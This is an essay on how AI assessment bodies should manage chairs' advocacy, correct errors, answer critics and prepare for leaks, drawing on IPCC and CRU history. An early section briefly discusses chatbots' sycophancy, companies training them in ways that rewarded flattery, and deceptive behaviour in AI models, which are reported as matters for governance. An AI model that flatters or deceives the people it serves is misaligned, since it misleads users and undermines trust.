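They also object that the Panel dwells on the weakness of AI governance instead of building on laws already in force, such as the EU's AI Act and China's binding rules on algorithms. They fear this will encourage governments to improvise. Their example is a US order of June 2026 that forced Anthropic to disable two models for 18 days. The order came before the report, so it illustrates improvised regulation but isn't evidence that the report encourages it. Still, a reader who learns mainly about gaps in governance will probably conclude that the world needs new institutions, so the choice of emphasis is political.

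In July the Panel's members listed subjects that their thematic briefs might cover, including the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance. The first two briefs were about loss of control and building AI capacity, neither of which was on the list. The members had left room for urgent subjects, and the break-in at Hugging Face was one. But without a published explanation, critics could easily see the choice as Bengio's.

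Salvaggio objects to the Panel's language. He compares official definitions of AI, starting with the OECD's from 2019, which described systems that people had designed to pursue "human-defined objectives". In 2023, the OECD dropped the references to design and to human-defined objectives. The EU's AI Act restored the word "designed", but the Panel removed it again, defining AI systems as machines that "perceive, learn and act". Salvaggio also objects to the Panel's statement that chatbots "have developed sycophancy", because companies trained the chatbots and chose to release them.

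His best argument is that naming those responsible does not break the rule against prescription. The IPCC attributes global warming to human activity as a finding of fact. "Companies trained chatbots in ways that rewarded flattery" is no more prescriptive than "burning coal releases carbon dioxide".

Salvaggio is less persuasive when he treats deceptive behaviour in AI models as something developers engineered. Developers can be responsible for behaviour they neither wanted nor predicted, and governments need to know both that the developers are responsible and that they failed to predict it. The Panel's members wrote, in a line Salvaggio praises, that design and deployment decisions are the main drivers of harm. An editor could apply that line to the rest of the text by naming the developer or deployer in each sentence about a harm, wherever the evidence identifies one.

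### Experiments on advocacy and trust

Experiments give only partial support to the InterAcademy Council committee's assumption that advocacy damages credibility. The Scientist's *The Science of Science Advocacy* reports that in 2017 John Kotcher and colleagues tested how 1,235 Americans reacted to statements by a fictitious climate scientist. His credibility suffered in only one of six cases, when he called for more nuclear power stations, according to PsyPost's *Public may be more accepting of advocacy by climate scientists* (2017). Simon Donner, a climate scientist quoted in *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017), welcomed the result but warned colleagues not to treat it as a "green light".

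Advocacy can even make a scientist more credible. In *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists*, van Sebille, Weel and colleagues (2026) gave 996 Dutch adults one of two texts about replacing garden tiles with plants. One was neutral. In the other, the scientist urged readers to remove their tiles and said he had removed his own. Readers found the advocate more credible overall, mainly because he seemed to care more about society, but they were no more likely to feel called to act. The second text also included personal details and admissions of uncertainty, so advocacy may not explain the whole difference. Few people feel strongly about garden tiles, so the result may not hold for more contentious topics.

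Two recent American studies tested protest, which is more confrontational. In *Out of the labs and into the streets* (Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron, 2025), 2,856 people read descriptions of a legal march or an act of civil disobedience against oil and gas drilling. They found a scientist who took part no less credible than one who only endorsed the protest, and taking part did not increase support for the protesters' cause. *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism* (Thürmer, Braid and colleagues, 2026) points out that the study did not measure the credibility of a scientist who neither joined nor endorsed the protest.

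Thürmer and colleagues ran two experiments in which each participant read about one scientist who was an activist and one who was not. In the first, with 491 people, scientists who attended rallies and wrote to politicians seemed slightly less competent and more hypocritical than those who gave public lectures, but no less persuasive. The difference was about 0.15 standard deviations. In the second, with 636 people, civil disobedience lowered both ratings of the scientist and trust in the scientist's field. Seeing the two scientists side by side may have made the difference more noticeable than it would be in real life.

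These studies suggest that mild advocacy for a popular cause does little to reduce a scientist's credibility, while controversial or disruptive advocacy reduces it slightly. Thürmer and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which opinion articles raised climate scientists' credibility, but only until the scientists recommended regulation. Bengio's call for a ban on superintelligence is closer to recommending regulation than to the advocacy about garden tiles.

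*Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (Cologna et al., 2025), a survey of 71,922 people, found that most people in most countries want scientists to be more involved in policymaking. But van Sebille and colleagues cite an earlier study, also led by Cologna, in which advocacy made a scientist seem less objective, though no less honest. An individual researcher might accept that loss, but an assessment body depends much more on seeming objective.

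None of these experiments involved the chair of an official assessment, a scientist working on AI, or an audience of government officials. The UN AI Panel could commission a better test before its 2027 report. Two groups would read the same finding, and only one would be told that a co-chair had campaigned for a ban. Detecting an effect as small as 0.15 standard deviations would take about 700 people in each group. Recruiting that many officials would be hard, but a survey company could easily find enough members of the public.

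### Four rules for an AI assessment

The first rule is to have different people speak on different subjects. The UN AI Panel's co-chairs could explain how it works and what it concluded overall, and leave questions about a particular finding to the members who know the evidence best. The UN expected more than 30 members at the July meeting in Geneva, so the panel has enough speakers. Much of Bengio's campaigning is about loss of control, so he should not be the only one to speak on it. Journalists will want him because he is famous, and coverage may shrink without him. A reasonable compromise is for him to appear with a member who is less worried about catastrophic risk.

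Second, the chairs need a script for questions about their personal views. It could be as short as this:

> The Panel doesn't recommend policies. We found that [the finding, in the report's words]. I have my own view of what governments should do, but I don't give it at Panel events.

Away from those events, chairs should write under their own affiliations and leave out their Panel titles. This won't be enough for someone as well known as Bengio, because newspapers will add the title themselves. He should also stop signing appeals for particular laws or bans while he chairs either body. That is a sacrifice for someone who believes the danger is urgent, and some good candidates would refuse the job on those terms. But he can still explain the evidence in public, and governments that dislike the findings would have one less reason to dismiss them.

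Third, authors should check all publicity against the report. Each section's author would compare every related sentence in the press release, including quotations from the chairs, with the text and restore any missing condition. Two or three people could do this in an afternoon. Ressa's statement that the risks are "too high" would have failed this check, and the release would have been duller without it. Statements by UN officials should go in a separate release, so that when Guterres tells governments not to wait, he does not seem to speak for the scientists.

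Fourth, the Panel should publish how it chooses its topics. Two pages would be enough to list the subjects it considered and who proposed them, and to explain how members weighed the severity of a harm, the number of people affected and the strength of the evidence. The Panel should also explain any departure from the list, such as the September brief. Critics would still disagree with some choices, but they could argue with the reasons instead of guessing at Bengio's influence.

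## Correcting errors and answering critics

If a report makes 1,000 checkable claims and each is 99.5% likely to be right, the chance that all of them are right is about 0.7% (0.995^1,000). Such a report would contain five errors on average. To have an even chance of containing no errors, it would need an error rate of about one in 1,400 claims. The IPCC's 2007 impacts volume had 938 pages. At ten claims a page and the same accuracy, it would have contained about 47 errors.

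More checking makes mistakes less likely, but no annual assessment has time to remove them all, so an assessment body has to decide in advance how it will respond when somebody finds one. The IPCC had not done so, and its leaders took ten weeks to go from dismissing critics of its claim about Himalayan glaciers to expressing regret.

### From dismissal to regret

- **10 November 2009.** Jairam Ramesh, India's environment minister, had just released a discussion paper by V.K. Raina, a former deputy head of the Geological Survey of India. Raina found no evidence that climate change had caused "abnormal" shrinking of the glaciers. Rajendra Pachauri, the IPCC's chairman, accused the ministry of "arrogance", according to Ramesh (2009), in *Pachauri Slams India's Glaciers Report*, a *Guardian* story whose author shares the minister's surname.
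- **Later in November.** Pallava Bagla, a journalist who wrote for *Science*, asked Pachauri about the 2035 date. By Bagla's account in The Times (2010), Pachauri replied, "I don't have anything to add on glaciers."
- **5 December.** The BBC published an article by Bagla in which the glaciologist Graham Cogley said the IPCC's authors had probably misread 2350 as 2035. The Copenhagen climate summit opened two days later and ended without a correction.
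- **9 January 2010.** Oneindia (2010) relayed a *New Scientist* report in which Pachauri called the Indian paper "voodoo science" and complained that it lacked peer review, although the IPCC's own source had not been through academic peer review either. Murari Lal, one of the chapter's leading authors, "outright rejected" the criticism.
- **19 January.** The IPCC had begun to review the claim, reported Vaughan (2010), in *UN climate scientists review Himalayan glaciers claim*. By then *New Scientist* had traced the date to its own 1999 interview.
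- **20 January.** The IPCC's leaders expressed regret.

Their one-page statement (IPCC, 2010) opened with a long quotation from another part of the 2007 assessment, which the leaders called "robust, appropriate, and entirely consistent with the underlying science". It then addressed the error without mentioning 2035, giving a better estimate, or crediting any of the people who had been right. Leaving out the date did not keep it out of the news. *Himalayan glacier melt overstated* (Doyle, 2010) gave the year in its first sentence, and *IPCC admits Himalayan glacier error* (Raloff) quoted most of the original sentence containing it.

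The leaders were right, however, to give the paragraph's exact location in a footnote and to disclose there that part of it also appeared in the volume's Technical Summary. Critics might otherwise have presented the repetition as a second discovery.

### What the delay cost

An admission in the second week of November would have come before the CRU emails appeared, when few journalists were looking for faults in the IPCC. By 20 January, reporters also wanted to know whether Pachauri had kept quiet to protect the Copenhagen summit. He told The Times that the error "never came to my attention" before the summit and "wasn't in the public sphere". The BBC article shows that the second statement was wrong. He may have missed the article, and we have only Bagla's word against his about their conversation. A log of reported errors would have shown who knew about the error and when.

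The statement of regret also did not end Pachauri's personal quarrel with Raina, who told The Hindu (2010) that he wanted Pachauri himself to apologize for the "voodoo science" remark. John Sauven of Greenpeace and the journalist George Monbiot, both supporters of strong action on climate change, called for Pachauri's resignation, according to Carbon Brief.

On 4 February, Jairam Ramesh said India would not go by "climate evangelists" like Pachauri. Governance Now's *Pachauri a climate evangelist, says Jairam* (2010) reports that he announced a national institute for Himalayan glaciology and an Indian network to assess climate change, amid signs that his ministry might stop funding the IPCC. By 1 September, however, India's government said it fully supported Pachauri, according to Daily Maverick's *India backs embattled IPCC chief* (2010). The damage done by the delay is hard to separate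 from that done by the emails and the other errors. But the calls for Pachauri to go were largely about his own conduct, and he could have avoided many of them by checking one paragraph in November.

### The error protocol of 2011

The IPCC's Bureau discussed a correction procedure in May 2010, and Pachauri submitted a proposal to member governments that October (IPCC 2010). The governments adopted the final version in May 2011, almost 16 months after the statement of regret, and amended it in 2013.

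The IPCC (2011) limited the protocol to errors of fact or accuracy that authors could have avoided with the information available when they wrote. Nobody can use it to reopen a difference of opinion or bring in later research. An alleged error in a chapter goes through these steps:

1. Anyone may report it to the IPCC's secretariat. The IPCC's *Errata* page asks for the person's name, telephone number, organisation and country, as well as the chapter, page and line.
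2. The secretariat acknowledges the claim, enters it in an internal log and forwards it to the current co-chairs of the responsible working group.
3. The co-chairs and their Bureau decide whether to act. They need consensus to dismiss a claim, so one member who takes it seriously can keep it alive.
4. They consult the chapter's leading authors. If the authors accept that they made a typographical error, support staff correct it. For other errors, the authors draft an erratum and the Bureau approves it. If the authors lack the expertise, a team with at least two outsiders drafts it within two months.
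5. If the authors deny the error, they explain why in writing. The co-chairs have two months to appoint a small group to judge the dispute, and the group has two months to report.
6. If the group finds an error and the authors still disagree, the IPCC's chair has two months to appoint at least three experts who worked on neither the old assessment nor the current one. They have two more months.
7. If agreement remains impossible, the chair signs a "Contested Erratum", which describes the claimed error and leaves it for a later assessment to resolve.

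The secretariat tells the complainant the outcome, and the IPCC and the working group post errata on their websites. A mistake in a Summary for Policymakers takes longer to correct. If it comes from a chapter, the process for correcting the chapter has to finish first. Member governments must then approve the correction, though they can delegate this to a smaller executive committee.

The protocol's strengths are that critics have one address to write to, authors cannot block a correction indefinitely, and the Contested Erratum informs readers of disputes the IPCC could not settle. But it would have handled the glacier error badly. Lal rejected the criticism, so the claim would have gone to steps 5 and 6, whose time limits total eight months. The IPCC's improvised response took less than two weeks from the *New Scientist* report. The protocol neither prohibits nor requires an early warning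 from the IPCC's leaders.

The protocol also sorts errors by where they appear and whether they are typographical, not by how much harm they could do. Writing 2035 for 2350, for example, is typographical in form. A good classification would sort errors first by whether correcting them changes what a reader would believe or do.

Another weakness is that the log is internal and the protocol does not require the IPCC to publish its reasons for rejecting a claim. A critic who receives a private refusal can present it however they like, and the next person to question the same passage has to start again.

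### What the AI bodies have

Neither AI body appears to have an error protocol or a public list of errata. Both have ways of updating their findings to reflect changes since publication, but this is different from acknowledging that a published finding was wrong. If a body only publishes updates, it can drop a mistake from the next edition without telling readers, and governments may go on citing the old edition.

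The *International AI Safety Report* handles updates well. Work on the first full edition ended on 5 December 2024, and OpenAI then announced much better test results from a model called o3. Bengio added a dated note at the front to warn readers that AI had gained capabilities since the text was written. The Key Updates, which PR Newswire's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025) describes as focused reports on critical developments, served the same purpose.

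Someone who finds a mistake has less help. The 2025 edition listed an address for enquiries at a UK government department, with the Scientific Lead as an additional contact for questions about content. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) kept the departmental address but dropped the Scientific Lead as a contact, and their contents page lists no errata. If the series has a correction rule, it is most likely in the *International AI Safety Report*'s principles and procedures, which have a separate government page where few readers who spot a wrong number will look.

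The UK government's page for the 2025 edition by Bengio and colleagues could mislead readers. It carries a notice that the publication "was withdrawn", which in science usually means that the authors no longer stand by it, but here means only that the report has moved to its own website. The page's change log has two entries, one for first publication on 29 January 2025 and one for translations of the executive summary on 18 February.

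The best change note in the International AI Safety Report series is on a press release. When the Office of the Chair reissued its announcement of the 2026 edition, it added a line explaining that the new version had an extra link and an extra quotation. The same practice would work for the report itself, where readers still have no explanation of the two conflicting figures for growth in computing power.

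The UN AI Panel wrote of "a commitment to revision" in its preliminary report, but set out no procedure for correcting errors. It could easily start with the duplicate entries in the reference list. They do no harm, but a critic who finds them will reasonably wonder how well the rest was checked. The Panel also needs to record versions. An edited version may replace its September brief, and readers who quoted the first one will need to know whether the substance changed.

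### A bad source in the 2025 report

In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), released a preprint on how AI affects research. A large American company had supposedly given 1,018 scientists an AI tool for discovering materials, with teams getting access in random order. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (Toner-Rodgers, 2024) reported that scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents, and that the best scientists nearly doubled their output while the bottom third gained little.

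The paper spread quickly. *Nature* and the technology news site The Decoder covered it. According to Stanford University's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct*, the *Economist* and the *Wall Street Journal* cited it, and two of MIT's leading economists praised it. Toner-Rodgers also submitted it to the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, one of the field's most respected journals.

On 16 May 2025, MIT stated in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" in Toner-Rodgers's paper. It asked the server hosting the preprint to mark it as withdrawn. Normally only an author can request that, but Toner-Rodgers had not done so even though MIT had told him to. The economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, whom he had thanked in the paper, also said that nobody should rely on its findings.

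MIT began its confidential review in early February and went public three months later. In between, the Congressional Research Service referred to the paper on 27 March and the European Central Bank did so on 1 April. Universities have good reasons to keep such inquiries private, including fairness to a student who may be innocent. But this means institutions will sometimes rely on new research that its critics already know to be in doubt.

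The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* also cited the preprint. Its section on labour markets referred to "recently observed large productivity impacts of narrow AI systems on scientific discovery", with Toner-Rodgers as the only source. The report came out days before MIT's review began, so it could not have taken the problem into account. But it treated the preprint's result as established and was cautious only about the next step, saying that general-purpose AI "could potentially" amplify such gains across more kinds of research. The evidence for that step was a separate study of which jobs AI could affect. The passage came under a heading sentence that said AI was "poised to drive gains in science and R&D". Without the preprint, the direct support for that claim was the study of jobs, which is much weaker evidence than a measured gain.

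No correction appears in the change log on the report's government page, and the writers do not appear to have published one elsewhere. They had people to ask. Acemoglu was a senior adviser to both the 2025 and 2026 editions, and Autor was an informal reviewer of the second. Neither wrote the sentence, but either could have told the writers in a minute that it had lost its source. An erratum could have been this short:

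> Section 2.3.1 cited a preprint by Aidan Toner-Rodgers as evidence that AI had made scientists more productive. In May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the paper's data. We withdraw the sentence. The section's other evidence on research is about which tasks AI could affect, and does not measure any gain in productivity.

Tracing the claim to its primary source would not have prevented this error, because the preprint was the primary source. A rule against preprints would have kept the claim out, but it would also have excluded most of the recent evidence on AI. The remaining option is to correct the report once the source proves unreliable.

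The IPCC's protocol would not cover this case if an AI assessment copied it word for word, because it applies only to errors that authors could have avoided at the time. The IPCC (2024) repeats that limit in a fact sheet. The limit suits an organisation that mostly cites journal articles, although journals retract papers too. An AI assessment should have a separate category, which does not require anyone to admit fault, for sources that prove unreliable after publication. A staff member could check the sources behind the main findings every three months for retractions, revised versions and public statements like MIT's. Checking 50 sources at ten minutes each would take about a day.

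### Whether admitting an error costs trust

Leaders often fear that a correction will hurt them more than the error. Research suggests that individual scientists exaggerate this danger. In a 2015 study by Adam Fetterman and Kai Sassenberg, 281 scientists judged imagined cases in which other researchers had failed to reproduce a finding. The scientists overestimated the harm to the original author's reputation, and thought better of an author who admitted being wrong than of one who did not. A year later, Charles Ebersole and colleagues reported similar results from surveys that included 4,786 American adults. People judged scientists more by how they responded to contrary evidence than by whether their first result had been true.

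Admitting an error can still damage credibility. In a 2016 experiment by Friederike Hendriks and colleagues, readers rated a science blogger as more honest and well-meaning when he pointed out a flaw in his own article than when someone else did, but the admission made him seem less expert. Corrections may hurt news organisations more. Freitag and colleagues found in 2023 that corrections on social media made readers' beliefs more accurate but reduced their trust in the outlet. Tobias Wingen and colleagues found in 2020 that learning about failed replications lowered trust in psychology as a field, and describing the field's reforms did little to restore it.

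These results conflict less than they seem to, because they compare admission with different alternatives. Admitting an error preserves more trust than denying it, but less than if nobody ever notices the error. An assessment body therefore has to estimate how likely the error is to be discovered. If being caught in a denial loses three times as much trust as an early admission, silence preserves more trust on average only when the chance of discovery is below one in three. The chance is surely higher than that for a prominent claim in a report that companies, governments and campaigners all read closely. It may be lower for a wrong page number, but correcting one loses almost no trust.

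Another reason to correct errors, apart from reputation, is that corrections can make readers' beliefs more accurate, as they did in Freitag's experiment. Governments pay for assessments to be better informed, so a body that hid an error to protect its standing would be failing at its main task.

### Sorting three errors

Suppose the UN AI Panel publishes its first full report in May 2027 and receives three complaints on Tuesday 1 June. The errors they report, described below, are invented for this example.

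| Error | Class | Who decides | Deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chapter dates a law to 2062; it took effect in 2026 | Typographical | A staff editor | Correction by 15 June |
| A chapter has outside evaluators testing a model before its release; they tested it six weeks afterwards | Factual, with no effect on the conclusions | The section's lead author drafts; a review editor approves | Reply by 3 June, correction by 22 June |
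| The summary has safeguards blocking 96% of dangerous requests; that was the easiest of three tests, and in the hardest they blocked 61% | Changes a headline finding | Two review editors and an outside specialist; the co-chairs sign | Warning by 2 June, decision by 8 June |

The most serious errors have the shortest deadlines because officials may already be acting on them. In the hardest test, the safeguards let through 39% of requests, almost ten times as many as the summary implied. The authors should help investigate but not make the decision, since they have the most to lose. The secretariat can run the log, but it should not judge the science because it belongs to a UN office with its own policy aims.

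The typographical error needs only one line:

> Section 2.4, third paragraph: for "2062", read "2026". Corrected 4 June 2027.

Before treating a wrong number, date or unit as a typographical error, the editor should ask an author whether a reader could have believed it. Readers will see that a law already in force cannot date from 2062, but many people believed the IPCC's claim that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035.

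The factual error calls for an explanation as well:

> Section 3.1 stated that outside evaluators tested the model before its release. They tested it six weeks afterwards. We misread the developer's account. The error does not change the section's conclusions. We corrected it on 18 June 2027 and thank [name] for reporting it.

For the headline finding, the Panel would publish two notices. The first commits it only to an answer:

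> 2 June: A reader has questioned our statement that safeguards blocked 96% of dangerous requests. We have looked at the source and think the statement may be seriously wrong. We ask readers not to rely on it. We will publish our decision by 8 June.

The second gives the wrong figure, the right one and the consequence, in that order:

> 8 June: We stated in our summary that safeguards blocked 96% of dangerous requests. That figure came from the easiest of three tests. In the hardest, they blocked 61%. The summary made safeguards look much more reliable than they are. We have corrected the report and all translations, and have written to every government that received it. [Name] reported our mistake.

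A company or government that dislikes a finding could abuse early warnings by filing a complaint just before a summit, hoping that a warning notice will cast doubt on the finding. The Panel should therefore issue a notice only after a review editor has checked the cited source and found that it seems to support the complaint. This check takes an hour or two, and it would have been enough to justify a notice about the glacier claim.

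Complainants should have to identify the passage and the evidence against it, which would also discourage mass complaints written by AI. The IPCC asks complainants for their employer and telephone number, but an AI assessment should not require either, because the person best placed to notice an error about a company's model may work for that company and have signed a nondisclosure agreement.

Finally, the log should be public and include rejected complaints, with the reasons for rejecting them. The corrected report needs a new version number and a list of changes at the front. The old version should stay online, with a prominent link to the new one, so that a government that quoted a number that was later corrected doesn't seem to have made it up.

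### A critic who is hostile but right

Raina was a difficult critic for the IPCC because he was only partly right. He was right that the glaciers were nowhere near disappearing, but his doubt that climate change had affected them was much more open to challenge. According to The Times, his paper did not mention the 2035 error. The environment minister who promoted the paper had called the IPCC "alarmist". Pachauri responded to the hostility and to Raina's weaker claim, and does not seem to have checked what his own report said about how soon the glaciers would disappear.

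He could have written this in mid-November 2009, after a few days of checking:

> You are right that Himalayan glaciers are not about to disappear. Our 2007 report gave 2035 as a likely date, but we can find no scientific basis for it and we withdraw it. We disagree with you about how far climate change has contributed to the glaciers' retreat, and our evidence is in the 2007 chapter on snow and ice. I apologise for criticising your ministry before I had checked our own text.

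The concession comes first and is unconditional. The remaining disagreement is specific enough for Raina to answer. There is no comment on his motives, which are irrelevant to how fast ice melts, and no general defence of climate science, which he had not asked for. Opponents would certainly have quoted the second and third sentences without the rest, but they did much the same with the statement of 20 January, when they could also add that the IPCC had resisted for ten weeks.

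Hostile critics often make several claims at once. In February 2010, newspapers and bloggers correctly reported an error about the Netherlands but also made a mostly mistaken attack on the Amazon passage. An assessment body should answer each claim separately and start with the ones it accepts, because readers are more likely to believe a rebuttal from someone who has just conceded a point. If a critic repeats a claim the body has already rebutted, a link to the published answer is enough.

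A person whom a critic has insulted should not write the reply. The day before the IPCC expressed regret, climate scientists at RealClimate argued that an organisation should be judged by how it deals with errors, not by whether it makes any. That is easier for a colleague to remember than for the person under attack. If a critic accuses Bengio of exaggerating the danger of AI and also finds a wrong number, a review editor should deal with the number, and Bengio can decide later whether to answer the accusation.

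## Preparing for private messages and drafts to become public

An assessment body can correct its reports, but its members also write thousands of messages that nobody checks. The scientists who wrote the CRU emails between 1996 and 2009 expected only colleagues to read them. When the messages spread online in November 2009, some of the most damaging phrases meant much less than they seemed to, while others meant what critics thought they did.

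### What the CRU emails contained

On 16 November 1999 Phil Jones told colleagues that he had used "Mike's Nature trick" to "hide the decline". The decline was in a set of tree-ring measurements, which followed thermometer readings until about 1960 and then diverged from them, but many people read his message as a confession that scientists had concealed a fall in global temperature. CRU scientists had already published papers about this divergence. The House of Commons committee concluded in *The disclosure of climate data from the Climatic Research Unit* (2010) that "trick" meant a neat way of handling data, and even Lord Lawson, a prominent critic, accepted that it wasn't sinister. But the context did not clear Jones completely, because he was describing the 1999 graph that Sir Muir Russell's inquiry judged misleading.

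In July 2004 Jones wrote that he and a colleague would keep two papers out of the next IPCC report, "even if we have to redefine what the peer-review literature is!" The published chapter still cited one of them, by the sceptics Ross McKitrick and Patrick Michaels. *The Independent Climate Change E-mails Review* (Russell, Boulton and colleagues, 2010) rejected the charge that Jones had misused the IPCC process, because he shared responsibility for the text with many other authors.

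The released emails were a tiny fraction of the messages on the university's backup server, and whoever released them had probably chosen them to support a point of view. Even so, some reflected well on the people who wrote them. In one, Keith Briffa of CRU warned that early climate data were much less reliable than they appeared.

The emails about sharing data are harder to excuse. Jones asked one critic why he should "make the data available" if the critic's aim was to find something wrong with it. In 2007 someone formally requested a list of the weather stations behind a global temperature record. The University of East Anglia (UEA) pointed to websites holding large amounts of data but did not identify the stations. After an appeal, it promised the list, then took about six months to provide it.

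This reluctance protected nothing, because anyone could download station data from public sources and the warming trend hardly depended on which stations they chose, as Russell and colleagues showed. They also thought CRU had helped to provoke a campaign of formal requests by being unhelpful earlier. UEA logged four requests about CRU in 2007, two in 2008, and some 60 in five days in July 2009. The July requests were clearly part of a campaign, as one still contained the template's instruction to insert the names of "5 or so countries".

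Jones's emails about deletion did the most lasting damage:

- **February 2005.** He wrote that if two critics learned of the UK's new Freedom of Information Act, "I think I'll delete the file rather than send to anyone."
- **9 May 2008.** He forwarded a request from David Holland, who wanted CRU scientists' correspondence about a chapter of the IPCC's 2007 assessment, and added, "We think we've found a way around this."
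- **29 May 2008.** He asked Michael Mann, "Can you delete any emails you may have had with Keith re AR4?" (AR4 was the 2007 assessment.) He wanted other colleagues to do the same.
- **December 2008.** He mentioned having deleted "loads of emails" about two months earlier. A week later he reported that the university's information officer had told him not to.

Many of the deleted emails had probably survived on the backup server and were among those published. The request to delete them became some of the strongest evidence against him.

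### What the inquiries found on openness

Russell and colleagues found "clear incitement to delete" emails but no evidence that anyone had tried to delete information after someone had requested it. The second finding seems generous, because Jones had Holland's request by 9 May and asked Mann to delete emails on the same subject 20 days later, though this does not prove that anyone deleted them.

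They also blamed the university's leaders. The information officer handled requests largely alone, felt like "the bull's eye at the centre of the target", and may have lacked the authority to challenge senior professors.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces Britain's information laws, handled the case badly. On 22 January 2010, before the ICO had investigated, its deputy commissioner told the press that UEA had not dealt with Holland's requests as the law required. He noted that destroying requested information to prevent its release is a crime, but that prosecutors had only six months to act. UEA first heard of this statement from a journalist. The Commons committee agreed that there was prima facie evidence of a breach but criticised the ICO for saying more than it could support.

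The ICO issued its formal decision on 7 July, the day Russell reported, and summarised it in *University of East Anglia* (2010). The ICO found that the university had answered one IPCC-related request late and failed to answer others. Nobody ruled on whether the deletions were criminal, so the public had only the emails to judge by. UEA later signed the first freedom-of-information undertaking the ICO had obtained, according to IT Pro's *ICO targets University for FOI procedures*. The dispute over data continued until June 2011, when the ICO's *Decision Notice* (2011) required UEA to release station data it had already shared with an American university.

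### How the IPCC handled leaked drafts

On 14 December 2012, a full draft of the physical science volume of the IPCC's fifth assessment appeared online, nine months before publication. Alec Rawls, a blogger who had registered as a reviewer, claimed the draft proved the sun's influence on the climate and that the authors were playing this down. According to the news agency AFP's *Major climate change report draft leaked online* (2012), Bob Ward of the London School of Economics replied that the draft contained strong arguments against this theory.

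The IPCC responded much faster than it had to the glacier error. In a two-sentence statement, the IPCC (2012) confirmed that material resembling a draft was online and promised more detail. Later that day, *Unauthorized posting of the draft of the Working Group I contribution* (2012) explained that drafts were works in progress and that the IPCC would not discuss their contents.

That last rule left outsiders like Ward to correct Rawls, when the IPCC could have pointed readers to the passage he had misread without defending the whole draft. Still, the leak revealed little. Alex Hall, a lead author, observed in Legal Planet's *Lastest IPCC assessment of future climate changes leaked in draft* (2012) that anyone who signed up as a reviewer could already read the drafts, though the leak would "muddy the waters" for the public.

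When drafts of the impacts volume appeared a few weeks later, the IPCC denied the accusation behind the leak, that it wanted to restrict comments. Its *Posting of the drafts of the Working Group II contribution* (2013) pointed out that anyone could submit them. That August, Reuters quoted a leaked final draft of the physical science summary.

Both sceptics and activists leak drafts. In August 2021 members of Scientist Rebellion, a group of activist researchers, leaked a draft IPCC summary on cutting emissions because they feared governments would weaken it. A reviewer who thinks an AI assessment exaggerates the danger might publish a draft to discredit it, and one who thinks a company has softened the report might publish the earlier wording.

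### How AI assessors' messages could come out

| Route | Who is most exposed | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | Everyone, including people they write to | Good security |
| Insiders | Anyone who shares drafts or holds meetings | Limited access; trust |
| Freedom-of-information requests | Government staff and employees of public universities | Legal exemptions |
| Demands from legislatures | Officials and companies | Negotiation; sometimes the courts |
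| Court discovery | Parties to a lawsuit, and outsiders with relevant documents | A judge's limits; confidentiality of legal advice |

An insider who exposes private material need not be an author. In October 2026, federal prosecutors charged a former OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive meeting room, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*. The charge is unproven, and the alleged target was the company's technology.

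**Freedom-of-information requests** are the most predictable way for the International AI Safety Report's private messages and drafts to become public. Part of its secretariat works inside the UK government, so anyone can ask for the correspondence it holds. Officials can withhold some material, for instance if releasing it would harm international relations. The ICO's *University of East Anglia* (2012) and the First-tier Tribunal's *Consent Order* (2012) record that the ICO accepted this argument in March 2012, when it let UEA withhold an attachment that IPCC support staff had emailed.

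The report's drafts also go to advisers abroad. The UK government's page *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) lists several who work for public bodies covered by their own countries' freedom of information laws. Someone who is refused a document in the UK can therefore request it in Canada or Australia.

Authors at public universities are in a less certain position. In the ICO's *University of Reading (Decision Notice)* (2010), the university at first overlooked much of its material on an employee's IPCC work and released it only during the investigation. Requests for academics' emails still succeed, at least in part. The ICO's *University of York* (2026) concerned a request for emails between four named people since January 2023, and the university had disclosed what it held, apart from some personal data.

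Holland lost the most important British case. In 2013 he asked the University of Cambridge for reports that Peter Wadhams, a professor there, had written as an IPCC review editor. In *Holland v Information Commissioner and University of Cambridge* (2016), the Upper Tribunal ruled that the university did not "hold" the reports, even if they had passed through its email system. The decision depended on the capacity in which Wadhams had acted. The judge agreed that a university receives an essay left in a tutor's pigeonhole, but not the tutor's bank statement delivered to the same place.

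Wadhams was unpaid, and the government, not Cambridge, had nominated him. A British professor who served on the UN AI Panel in a personal capacity would probably have similar protection. A professor whose university counts work on the International AI Safety Report as part of the job would have less, and the ruling would not protect officials in the secretariat. The ruling also has no force outside Britain. In the United States, public universities are subject to state laws, which vary. In 2014, Virginia's Supreme Court let the University of Virginia withhold Mann's emails.

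The ruling also shows that Jones's deletions may have been unnecessary. He had argued in 2008 that UEA need not release IPCC work because it was outside the university's remit. Eight years later, Cambridge openly made a similar argument and won without deleting anything.

Legislatures have broad powers to demand papers. In 2015 the science committee of the US House of Representatives subpoenaed emails about a global temperature study by government scientists. In 2018 a House of Commons committee obtained internal Facebook documents from a visiting American businessman, whose company had received them in a California lawsuit. The committee published them even though the court had sealed them. State officials can also demand papers, though judges sometimes stop them, as Reason reported in *Court Blocks W. Va. AG's Subpoena to Environmentalist Nonprofits* (2026).

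### What courts have drawn out of AI companies and their critics

In US lawsuits, each side must hand over relevant documents in a process called discovery. Either side can also send subpoenas, which are legally enforceable demands, to people outside the case.

In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed some of its critics. Elon Musk, one of its co-founders, was suing to stop it from becoming a conventional for-profit company, and OpenAI suspected that he was behind other opposition. At least seven nonprofits received subpoenas, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). One was Encode, which campaigns on AI safety. *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that Encode's lawyer, Nathan Calvin, received a second subpoena in his own name. Another subpoena went to The Midas Project, whose founder is its only employee. The process server arrived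 on the evening of 19 August, according to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025).

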